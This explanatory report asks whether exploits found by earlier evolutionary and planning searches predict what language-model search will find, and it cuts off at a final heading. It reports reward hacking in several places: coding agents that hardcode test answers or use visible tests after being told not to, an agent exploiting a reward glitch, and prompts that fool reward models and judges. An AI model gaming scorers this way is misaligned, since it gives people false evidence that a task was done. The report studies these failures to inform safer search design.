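# Do exploits found by earlier search systems predict what language-model search will do?

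## What is searched, what scores it, and what counts as an exploit

In artificial intelligence, search means producing many candidate solutions to a problem, scoring them automatically and keeping those with the best scores. For decades programmers have used it to evolve computer programs, plan the movements of robots and repair faulty software. The top-scoring candidates do not always do the job. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected about sixty cases in which automated systems satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

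Today the candidates often come from language models, which are neural networks trained to continue human text. A model asked the same question a hundred times gives a hundred somewhat different answers, and a second program can pick among them. This is similar enough to the older systems to raise the question of whether the exploits they found predict what a search over language-model outputs will find.

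Earlier search systems and language-model search both have four parts. A proposer, which may be random mutation, a planner or a language model, generates candidates, and a scorer grades them. A selection rule determines which candidates survive, and a budget limits how many the system can generate and grade. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes language-model search in nearly these terms, as a proposal distribution and a verifier that selects from it.

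The proposer has changed the most. Older evolutionary systems relied on blind variation, random changes made without any learned knowledge of what a sensible solution looks like. A language model starts with a pretrained prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to outputs after training on human text but before any search or reinforcement learning. This prior makes a working sort routine a likely response to a request for one, and a page of random symbols extremely unlikely.

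### How the searches run

Best-of-n is the simplest method. The model independently writes n complete answers to the prompt, the scorer grades each finished answer once, and the search returns the one with the highest grade. Snell and colleagues use a variant that adds up the grades of all candidates reaching the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so several decent solutions that agree can beat a single high-scoring one.

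Beam search scores answers while they are still incomplete. In the version that Snell and colleagues tested on mathematics problems, the model writes N possible first steps, the scorer grades each, and the search keeps the best N/M. The model then writes M continuations of each remaining step, which restores the number to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end or forty rounds have passed. With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four of the sixteen steps, and the model writes four continuations of each. The search therefore drops a solution that gets a low grade at step two, even if it might have recovered at step five. It also keeps a step that earned its high grade through a defect in the scorer, and the model builds four continuations on it. Lookahead search, a variant that uses more compute, lets the model write up to k steps further before the scorer grades the current one.

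Monte Carlo tree search came to language models from game-playing programs. It stores a tree of partial solutions and can return to a branch it had left. Each round starts at the root and moves down to a leaf, choosing at every fork the branch with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus that shrinks as visits to that branch accumulate. The model then writes one or more next steps from that leaf. The scorer grades the new node, either directly or after the model has completed the solution. The search adds this grade to the record of every node on the path, which changes where the next round goes. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics. It also describes versions that favour branches the model itself finds probable, so the model's probabilities affect both which steps it writes and which branches the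 search explores.

Evolutionary program search modifies complete programs over many generations. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with four stages: a database holds a population of scored programs, a selection rule picks parents (usually high scorers), the proposer modifies them, and an evaluation function runs each new program and adds it to the database with its score. Each round therefore starts from the task and the best earlier attempts. Systems differ in which programs they keep. In OpenEvolve, an open-source system, the archive has separate cells for programs of different length and style, and according to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a new program is kept only if its cell is empty or it outscores the program already there.

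Language-model search uses the same loop as earlier systems but modifies programs differently. A classical system altered statements at random, while a language model reads the parent program and rewrites part of it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that these edits are "not random character flips". They worked with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that needs thousands of model samples, compared with the millions used by its predecessor, FunSearch.

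### What the scorers leave unchecked

Many of the older systems used a physics simulator as the scorer. Language-model search mostly uses test suites, process reward models and judges. Each reduces a complex requirement to a small signal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this as lossy compression, in which different behaviours end up with the same score.

A test suite runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it doesn't check the program on any other input. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which examines SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, distinguishes two kinds of gap: code that the tests never run, and code that they run without checking the requirement that matters. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to tasks whose original suites were inadequate, and found that 28.4% of the patches that had passed in one version of SWE-bench,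 and 15.7% in another, were wrong.

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the score: the probability that the current step is correct, given the problem and earlier steps, or the probability that a solution continuing from this step will reach the right final answer. Either way, the score is a prediction from text that no program checks. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often score plausible but incorrect steps highly. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, even in solutions that fail.

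A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output, usually against a written rubric. It can assess qualities that tests don't check, such as whether an explanation makes sense, but its verdict depends on how it interprets the rubric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a prompt revision that adopted vocabulary that a judge scored favorably. The revision raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

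### A sorting task with three tests

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the scorer runs three tests with the inputs [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9, 7, 8]. Candidate A swaps neighbouring numbers until no pair is out of order. Candidate B looks up its input in a table that contains only the three test inputs and their sorted versions. Both pass all three tests, but candidate B can't sort [2, 1] because that list isn't in its table.

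Blind mutation would reach B in stages. An early mutant ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3]. It passes one test, which is more than most random programs pass, so it becomes a parent. A later mutation adds a branch that returns [4, 5] for lists of two numbers, and the score rises to two. Another mutation adds the last entry. Selection keeps each change that matches one more expected output, even though nothing in the process has read the tests.

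That path exists only if the programming language allows it. Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, evolved sorting programs by random mutation and crossover and graded them on three lists, of 10, 30 and 50 numbers. The simplest instruction set had two statements, a loop and a compare-and-swap. Neither can write a number into the list, so a program cannot contain a table of answers. About one in 760 random programs sorted correctly without any evolution. Stimpson also drew new lists every generation, because with fixed lists a second instruction set sometimes failed to produce a working sort. Blind search against a few examples can do quite well under such restrictions. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) tested six random search methods on list-manipulation tasks, and 82% to 96% of the programs that fitted the given examples also passed a hundred new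 ones.

A language model can write B in one draw if the tests are in its prompt or in a file it can open. Models do use tests they can see. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that showing models the tests led to 213 to 230 newly solved tasks, and still led to 211 to 227 when the models were told not to use them. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since tests also clarify what a task requires. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for hardcoded answers directly by giving coding agents hard programming problems with most of the tests in an open file. On 145 well-posed problems, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, Codex hardcoded answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

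Mutation and the language model reach B by different routes, so blocking one can leave the other open. Hiding the tests blocks the language model, which then has no answers to copy, but mutation can still reach B as long as each extra test passed raises the score. All-or-nothing grading blocks mutation by removing that partial credit, but a language model that can see the tests can still copy the answers.

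An exploit's propensity is how often a proposer produces it in ordinary sampling. Its exposure is that propensity multiplied by the chance that the scorer accepts it, which gives the expected rate of rewarded exploits. Suppose that in the sorting task a model writes the table with probability e and a correct sort with probability h, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. If the search returns a passing program, that program is the table with probability e/(e + h), regardless of n. When e = 0.001, this probability is about 0.1% if h = 0.9 and 91% if h = 0.0001.

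Budget matters much more when an exploit can outscore honest work. In 256 draws, an exploit with a propensity of 0.001 turns up at least once about 23% of the time, and one appearance is enough for it to be selected if it has the highest score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports an uncapped score of this kind. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and the best valid sum was about 2.636. Without a check for exploits, the search recorded scores above ten billion.

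### Exploits, lucky errors and odd solutions

An exploit is a candidate that scores high because of an error or omission in the scorer and does not do the intended task. The table in the sorting example is one. AlphaEvolve runs have produced others. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes programs that got a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected data type. Georgiev and colleagues found loopholes where their checker had replaced a global condition, such as positivity, with a discrete approximation.

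Many wrong answers score well by luck. Candidate C makes a single pass through the list, swapping neighbours that are out of order. It happens to sort all three test lists but fails on [3, 2, 1]. Like B, C is wrong and passed only because the test suite is thin, and held-out tests would reject both. They differ in whether the method still passes when the test lists change. If the three lists are replaced with three random orderings of three numbers, a single pass sorts all of them about 30% of the time. A proposer that copies answers out of the test file passes every time, and so would a fresh run of mutation that had built a table for the new lists. With a noisy judge, the equivalent check is to ask for the grade again. A high grade that came from luck tends to drop on the second grading, whereas one that rests on a fixed preference of the judge stays high.

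Figures for wrong-but-passing programs, including those from UTBoost, mix the two, and only reading the code can separate them. Even then, some cases fall between the two. Gabor and colleagues put heuristic solutions in a separate category. An example is a program that solves small inputs correctly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. They found heuristic solutions in 20.7% of Claude Code's attempts on well-posed problems and declined to call them clear reward hacking.

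Whether a candidate is an exploit depends on what somebody wanted from it, so strangeness is a poor guide. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, searched for fast sorting routines at the level of machine instructions. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) says that one shortcut it found "looks like a mistake". The shortcut works, and for lists of three the scorer had tested every combination. A stored answer is not always cheating either. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) allows hard-coded patterns because the task is to produce a mathematical object, and a correct checker can confirm that the object has the required property. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and say they have no objective way to distinguish the good end from the bad.

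### Search is not reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning and inference-time search both use a "reward", but Wei and colleagues distinguish between its effects in each. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the model's weights, so behaviour that scored well becomes more likely on later problems too. In inference-time search, the weights stay fixed, and the reward only guides the choice among candidates for the current problem. Best-of-n can therefore return a table of stored answers without changing how likely the model is to write one on later problems.

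Exploits can still accumulate when the model's weights are fixed. Evolutionary program search stores earlier programs in a database, and Ishibashi and colleagues warn that an exploit with an inflated score can become a parent of most later programs. Developers also train models on solutions that a search has found, which can carry an exploit from the search into the weights.

### Where old and new search differ

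Five differences bear on whether the old record is a good guide.

1. The proposer's knowledge. Random mutation starts with an instruction set and nothing else, while a language model has seen a great deal of human code, shortcuts included. In the circle-packing search, a checking agent flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one configuration and 16.6% in another, and none of the weaker model's. That is one task with two runs per configuration, so it is a hint at most.

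2. The distance that search travels from the proposer's usual output, which researchers measure as KL divergence, in nats. Best-of-n can return only what the model wrote unaided. An evolutionary run feeds selected programs back into the prompt for hundreds of rounds and may end somewhere the model would almost never have started.

3. Where the scorer errs. Wahi calculated the effect of best-of-n in a toy model with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrated rare bad outputs, true quality rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n grew and then fell to 0.10. When it overrated a common bad output, quality deteriorated from the starting point. A short distance is no protection if the error lies close by.

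4. Later reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a model further before anyone searches over its outputs, and rewards from imperfect tests could raise the propensity of exploits that were rare in the pretrained prior.

5. What an exploit does once it runs. The sliding robot stayed inside its simulator, and candidate B merely returns a wrong list. A coding agent with access to files can rewrite the tests themselves.

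## The view that exploits from earlier search systems carry over

On one view, the exploits found by earlier search systems are a good guide to what language-model search will do, because exploits come from flawed scorers and selection, and language-model search has both. If a scorer overrates some candidates and the search keeps those with the highest scores, the overrated candidates tend to win, whether random mutation or a language model produced them. Support for this view comes from a long list of incidents and from a statistical argument that assumes little about where the candidates come from.

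### Exploits in digital evolution

The best-known list is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), which contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Several are detailed enough to show how the score led to the exploit.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike motion. The winners were tall and rigid, and they gained their speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. The physics was sound in this case, but the score counted speed that came only from a creature's initial height. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

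Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, so he first scored the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The new winners had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better.

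Other exploits came from errors in the simulator. One simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using larger time steps for creatures with few cells. The creatures that evolved had only a few cells. In a single large step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. This gave the creatures free energy, and they vibrated across the floor.

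In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Controllers with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the computed force was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so his system measured every new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria then randomized the inputs. The organisms sped up their replication by performing certain tasks, and they evolved to perform these only some of the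 time, so one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

As in the sorting example, random changes and selection were enough to find each flaw. Krcah and Ofria found that closing one loophole led to another, because the same selection continued under the repaired scorer.

### Planners and learned world models

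Planners have produced exploits too. A planner tries out sequences of actions in a simulation and carries out the one with the best predicted result. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a planner for Nintendo games. The program took a recording of a person playing and looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, assuming that winning means some number goes up. It then searched for button presses that raised those numbers. Murphy lists exploiting bugs among the program's results. The scores it derived were also flawed. One objective for Super Mario Bros. climbed smoothly during level transitions, when the game ignores button presses.

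Some systems replace the hand-written simulator with a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict what will happen next. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, evolved a small controller inside a learned version of the video game Doom, where the task was to survive monsters that throw fireballs. The controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing, and sometimes made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber say the controller found these exploits because it could read the model's internal state and because its movements led to situations far from the training data, where the model's predictions were wrong. According to the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a controller could get a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time inside the model and then do worse than random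 play in the real game.

Later studies found similar failures. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found actions that, according to its learned model, would make a humanoid robot float in midair. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a ten-hero battle game, and the policy won no games in the real one. Its reward inside the model was only weakly related to real wins. The model was well calibrated on its training games, but it predicted 1.79 times the real number of fallen towers in the games that the policy played.

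*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners fail in this way. One of the planners, the cross-entropy method (CEM), draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, normally for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues tested the current plan after every round by carrying it out. On a task that involved moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the predicted cost kept falling. The extra search had replaced working plans with plans that failed despite their lower predicted cost.

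### The optimizer's curse

A general statistical effect helps explain these results. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that if people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate. This holds even when the estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest one favours options that were overestimated.

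Suppose every candidate has a true value of 0, and the scorer adds to each an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each candidate's expected score is 0. With two candidates, however, the expected top score is 1/√π, or about 0.56. It rises to about 3.24 with a thousand candidates and about 4.9 with a million. The top score is entirely error, since the winner's true value is still 0.

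The effect is especially large when the options' true values are equal. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated the expected disappointment and confirmed that it shrinks as the true values differ more. A clearly better option tends to be chosen even when its value isn't overestimated.

A search can overestimate its winner's value and still choose well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats overestimation of the winner and regret over the choice as separate problems that call for different corrections. In the example above, the search loses nothing because all the candidates are equally good. Now suppose their true values also vary, independently of the errors and with the same spread. The highest scorer among a thousand candidates then has an expected score of about 4.58, half of which comes from its true value. It is still far better than an average candidate,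 and a larger search would improve the winner further. Ordinary noise therefore cannot explain Feldt's controllers or the falling success rate that Tian and colleagues measured.

Those cases require errors that are very large or that favour bad candidates. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is worthless but triggers a flaw that gives it a score of 10. Ordinary candidates hardly ever score that high, so this one wins nearly every time it appears, like the earlier exploits that outscored honest work. A search that draws two candidates will rarely include such a candidate, but one that draws ten thousand almost certainly will, so more search makes the result worse.

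### Searching every possible plan

Some alignment researchers make a stronger argument that does not depend on chance. They consider an AI system in which one part proposes plans and another, the grader, predicts how well each plan would work. The first part aims only for the highest grade and can consider every possible plan. The grader may be accurate on ordinary plans, but these are a tiny fraction of the plans it would have to grade. With Murphy's planner, for example, the game reads one of 256 possible button combinations about 60 times a second, so a single second of play allows 256⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 10¹⁴⁴.

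If even one plan in such a space earns an undeserved grade above that of the best honest plan, a complete search will return that plan or one with an even higher undeserved grade. A better grader makes fewer errors, but the search still selects for those that remain. If the part that proposes plans also becomes more capable, it may work out how the grader judges plans and design plans to exploit that. The researchers who make this argument conclude that developers should not build systems whose goal is a high grade, because the part that proposes plans is always trying to fool the grader.

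The danger comes from searching for high grades over a space too large for anyone to check, so the argument does not apply to every choice by score. A traveller who compares four routes and takes the one that looks fastest runs little risk, because none of the four was designed to look fast. A grader that approves only a short list of plans known to be good is also safe.

### What the argument assumes about the proposer

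A search that covers every plan finds the same maximum whatever proposer it uses. Real searches draw only a limited number of candidates, so two properties of the proposer affect what they find.

One is how often it produces candidates that the scorer badly overrates. The example with the worthless candidate assumed a rate of one in a thousand. If the true rate were one in a billion, a thousand draws would almost never include such a candidate.

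The other is how much the errors differ between candidates. If a language model writes a thousand versions of the same solution, the scorer will probably make much the same mistake on all of them. If the errors in the first example had a correlation of 0.9, the expected top score among a thousand candidates would fall from 3.24 to about 1.03, roughly what four independent candidates would give. Any error that all the versions share would remain, but selection would not increase it.

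If the proposer made no difference, a language model should find much the same exploits as random mutation, given the same scorer and budget. A model asked to write Feldt's braking controller would find the overflow about as often as evolution did. Neither the instructions in the prompt nor the choice of model would change that rate.

Tian and colleagues ran two planners on some of the same world models, which allows a partial test. The planners, CEM and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), both sample action sequences and favour those with low predicted cost. The table gives the percentage of problems that each planner solved at some point in its search but failed with its final plan.

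| Task | World model | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 68% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 32% |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% | 17% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% | 7% |

On the Wall task, changing the world model made a larger difference than changing the planner. This fits the view that the scorer matters most, but the two planners are similar, and neither has learned which plans are sensible.

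*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared two ways of proposing moves in MuZero, a game-playing system that plans by tree search in a model it has learned. In one, MuZero's trained policy guided the search towards moves that had worked before. In the other, all moves were equally likely. The guided search stayed closer to familiar moves, and the model made smaller errors in predicting value than it did in the unguided search. But the guidance also limited the benefit of planning, which could not outperform the guiding policy in the game Breakout.

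The strict carry-over view, that the proposer makes no difference, is therefore hard to defend. In the circle-packing search described earlier, the checking agent flagged programs by the stronger model and none by the weaker one, which also counts against this view. It remains plausible that a learned proposer changes which exploits appear and how often, without eliminating them.

### How much the record proves

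Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and picked the best for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of its 32 anecdotes are about elegant solutions or parallels with biology rather than exploits. Nobody counted the evolutionary runs in which nothing strange happened, so the collection cannot show how common exploits are. Their statement that badly specified scores are probably the most common source of surprise applies only to runs that surprised someone.

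Defenders can answer that the bias also works in the other direction because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and never publish it. Tian and colleagues also report some of the missing rates. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 0% and 68% of the problems that the planner had already solved. The figure was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. Exploits are evidently not just rare curiosities in this setting, but the range is too wide to give a useful base rate for a different kind of search.

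Another objection is that many of the old exploits depended on physics engines, which aren't involved when a language model writes a proof or a process reward model scores one. This is a good reason not to expect the same exploits again, but a weaker reason to expect none, because exploits have also appeared without physics engines. Evolutionary program-repair tools, for example, have satisfied their tests without fixing the bug. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case with no simulator at all, in which researchers evolved a physical circuit to generate a steady signal. The circuit scored well by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

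Dharna and colleagues also reply most directly to the claim that language models are different. In a sequel to the Lehman collection, with 26 anecdotes, they argue that large pretrained models "supercharge" the old failures rather than remove them. Two of their cases closely resemble the searches this report considers.

ACES fills an archive with programming puzzles that require different skills. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills that each puzzle needs. In a run that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use. The labelling model included those skills in its labels, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

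The other is Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A reward model scored each answer by estimating the probability that it was unsafe. The search found strange prompts that led the reward model to misclassify safe answers as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time was harder to fool.

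These two cases support carry-over in different ways. Like the old exploits, the odd prompts in Rainbow Teaming worked by giving the scorer inputs far from anything it had been trained on. The ACES exploit was an ordinary code comment in English, which random changes to code would be very unlikely to produce. The general pattern carried over, but a list of the old exploits would not have included this one.

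The sequel has the same weakness as the original, because its authors also selected the anecdotes. Of its six cases about large pretrained models, three involve further training that changed a model's weights, so they are not evidence about search alone. One of the three suggests that the proposer matters. Researchers at OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent on videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to craft tools. The agent found a glitch that earned the reward for an item without making it. A version with extra training on the opening minutes of human games did not develop this habit, which the researchers attributed to its stronger initial tendency to craft items properly.

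The objection to the argument about searching every plan is that nobody runs such a search. Language-model systems grade hundreds or thousands of candidates, most of which are ordinary attempts at the task. Defenders can reply that exploits can appear without a complete search. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, CEM's success rate peaked after 3,300 action sequences and then fell, and the usual 30 rounds examined only 9,000. It fell so early because each round started from the previous round's highest-scoring sequences, which moved the proposals towards the model's errors. Evolutionary program search has a similar feedback loop, but best-of-n does not.

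Tian and colleagues also tried restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data. On the Wall task, the final plan failed on 37% of solved problems, down from 52%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the share stayed at 16%, because the planner combined individually normal actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. A language model could likewise combine ordinary-looking steps into a solution that its scorer wrongly rates highly. But a limit on the size of each action is a much weaker constraint than a pretrained prior, which also makes some combinations of steps far more likely than others.

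## The view that a pretrained prior keeps search near intended solutions

Other researchers think the old exploits are a poor guide, because a language model's pretrained prior makes most of its proposals sensible attempts at the task. The scorer therefore has few chances to reward a bad one. Feldt's search for aircraft controllers found the overflow because nothing kept mutation away from absurd braking forces. A language model would mostly write controllers that brake moderately, so it would rarely trigger the overflow.

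Support for this view comes from a debate among alignment researchers about whether sampling from a model is a form of maximization, and from two philosophers who write about AI agents whose goals are stated in plain English.

### Drawing plausible plans and filtering them

The debate grew out of the argument about searching every possible plan. Some researchers replied that neither people nor useful AI systems have to choose plans this way. They can combine a generative model, which has learned what real plans look like and produces similar ones, with a classifier, which estimates whether a plan would achieve the goal. Without the generative model, searching for the highest classifier output would probably yield noise that happens to trigger the classifier, though it might yield a coherent but useless plan, such as a plan to make another plan.

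Image generators show that a search can stay close to a learned prior and still produce something new. Many of them start from random noise and clean it up in small steps. At each step, one signal pulls the picture towards what real pictures look like, and another pulls it towards the user's description. Putting all the weight on the description produces dreamlike garbage that a classifier still rates as a good match, while putting none on it produces natural-looking pictures unrelated to the request. Settings in between give believable pictures, including pictures of scenes that appear nowhere in the training data.

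Critics answered that this is still a search for high grades, with "looks like a normal plan" added to the rubric, so a strong enough search would find plans that only seem normal. This would be a serious problem for a system that scored plans for normality and maximized the score. Sampling from a model that mostly writes normal plans avoids the problem because it doesn't require scoring them for normality.

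A stronger objection is that choosing among two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety then depends on how the system came up with them. An older proposal called the quantilizer has the same problem. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that a quantilizer needs a base distribution of outputs that people consider normal, a ranking of those outputs and a fraction q. It returns a random output from the top q of the distribution, such as the best 10% when q = 0.1. When q = 0, it is an ordinary maximizer.

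A quantilizer can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1/q. If the base distribution produces an exploit once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns it at most once in 100,000. A smaller q raises scores but weakens this protection. The protection also assumes a base distribution that one could sample many times without drawing something bad, and nobody knows how to write one down. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a generative model on human actions instead. A pretrained language model is a rough version of such a model, but its training text also records things that people should not have done.

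### Sampling as a kind of maximization

One participant in the debate argued that sampling and maximizing are closer than they look, and supported this with a short derivation. Let M(x) be the probability that the model writes output x, and u(x) the score of that output. Let Π be the distribution of outputs after the search. The aim is to choose Π so that the average score is high, with the KL divergence from M as a penalty for moving away from the model's own distribution:

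J(Π) = Σ Π(x) u(x) − Σ Π(x) log [Π(x) / M(x)]

J(Π) = −Σ Π(x) log [Π(x) / (M(x) exp(u(x)))]

J(Π) = log Z − KL(Π ‖ Π*), where Π*(x) = M(x) exp(u(x)) / Z

The second line merges the two sums. In the third, Z is the sum of M(x) exp(u(x)) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities in Π* add up to one. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and log Z doesn't depend on Π, so the best choice is Π = Π*. The ideal search therefore takes the prior, multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its score, and rescales.

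If the penalty has a weight λ, the result is proportional to M(x) exp(u(x)/λ). *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) derives this kind of trade-off between a target utility and a penalty for deviating from a reference distribution, for decision-makers with limited resources. Without the penalty, which corresponds to λ approaching zero in the formula above, the rule reduces to ordinary maximization of expected utility.

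Conditioning is a limiting case. Suppose u(x) is 0 for programs that pass the test suite and minus infinity for programs that fail. Then exp(u(x)) is 1 for passing programs and 0 for the rest, so Π* is the model's own distribution restricted to programs that pass. In the sorting task, the table of stored answers then has a share of e/(e + h), the same as under best-of-n.

The participants disagreed about what follows from the derivation. The researcher who gave it thought the standard warnings about maximization therefore apply to conditioning too, particularly when a system conditions on something extremely unlikely. The opposing researcher accepted that conditioning solves a maximization problem over distributions, but denied that drawing a sample from the resulting distribution is the same as searching for the single best output. Another participant remarked that anyone can describe any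 procedure as maximization by giving a score of 1 to whatever it returns and 0 to everything else. Such a description doesn't make the procedure dangerous. The derivation is more informative because it keeps the original score u and shows how much influence u has.

Suppose a model writes an honest solution almost every time and an exploit once in a million draws. The honest solution scores 3 and the exploit scores 10. With λ = 1, the exploit's probability under Π* is about 0.1%. With λ = 0.5, it is about 55%. The exploit is more likely than the honest solution when the difference in their scores, divided by λ, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of their prior probabilities, which is about 13.8 here.

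The type of scorer therefore matters. A pass-or-fail test scores an exploit no higher than an honest solution that passes, so the prior decides between them. An uncapped score can rate the exploit far higher, as in the circle-packing search. To offset that advantage, λ would have to be so large that score differences between honest programs no longer affected the outcome.

Developers use the same penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls it a popular way to keep a system close to a familiar base policy, and a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic behaviour even though it means giving up the best possible policy. The penalty is large when the new policy relies on actions that the base policy hardly ever takes, but it is averaged over everything the policy does. If the base policy uses an exploit with probability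 one in a million, making the exploit certain adds 13.8 nats to the penalty, while raising its probability to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08.

### Five essays in praise of a company

A participant who doubted the derivation offered a counterexample. Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or a piece of one). One method has the model write five essays and keeps the one a sentiment classifier rates most positive. The other searches every possible 600-token text for the one with the highest u(x) + λ log M(x), where u is the classifier's score. The participant expected the first method to return a reasonable essay and the second to return "good good good" all the way to the end, even though the second seems to include the same penalty as the derivation.

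One suggested reason is that language models learn to predict the next token of natural text. A search over all texts also relies on their probability estimates for bizarre texts, and those estimates may be far too high.

A perfect model of language would have the same problem, because natural essays are so numerous that each one is extremely improbable. Suppose each of a natural essay's 600 tokens is a choice between two equally likely options. There are then 2⁶⁰⁰ such essays, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸¹. A text that repeats one word is very unlikely to start, but after a few repetitions another is almost certain. If the first ten together have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and each later one has a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³, roughly 10¹⁵⁸ times that of any single natural essay. If the classifier also rates it at least as highly as the natural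 essays, it scores higher than they do overall for every positive λ.

Five samples from the model would almost never include it, because natural essays together have nearly all of the probability, even though each one has almost none.

The researcher who gave the derivation answered that the second method leaves out the entropy of Π, which measures how widely Π spreads over different outputs. The derivation's full objective contains this entropy as well as the average score and the average log-probability, because KL divergence depends on the whole distribution Π and not only on the log-probability of one text. The table compares the two options with λ = 1, assuming that natural essays get an average sentiment score of 0.9 and the repeated word gets 1.0.

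| Quantity | Natural essays, in the model's own proportions | "Good" repeated, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average log-probability | −416 | −52 |
| Entropy | 416 | 0 |
| Total without entropy | −415.1 | −51.0 |
| Total with entropy | 0.9 | −51.0 |

The natural essays beat the repeated word when the entropy term is included, but lose by a wide margin when it is left out. The counterexample therefore does not invalidate the derivation, but it supports the original claim that drawing and filtering outputs differs from searching for the single best one.

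In this example, even the correct penalty fails once λ falls below about 0.002, because the repeated word then overtakes the natural essays. By that point the search has moved about 52 nats from the prior, whereas best-of-n with 10,000 draws can move at most about 9.

Degenerate text also appears in searches that use no classifier and only look for the model's most probable output. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) introduces a beam search that looks for high-likelihood text on the condition that it isn't degenerate (empty or repetitive, for example). A developer who wants the prior to keep search near intended solutions should therefore sample candidates from the model. Adding each candidate's log-probability to its score and searching hard for the highest total can lead away from normal text.

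### Goals in plain English

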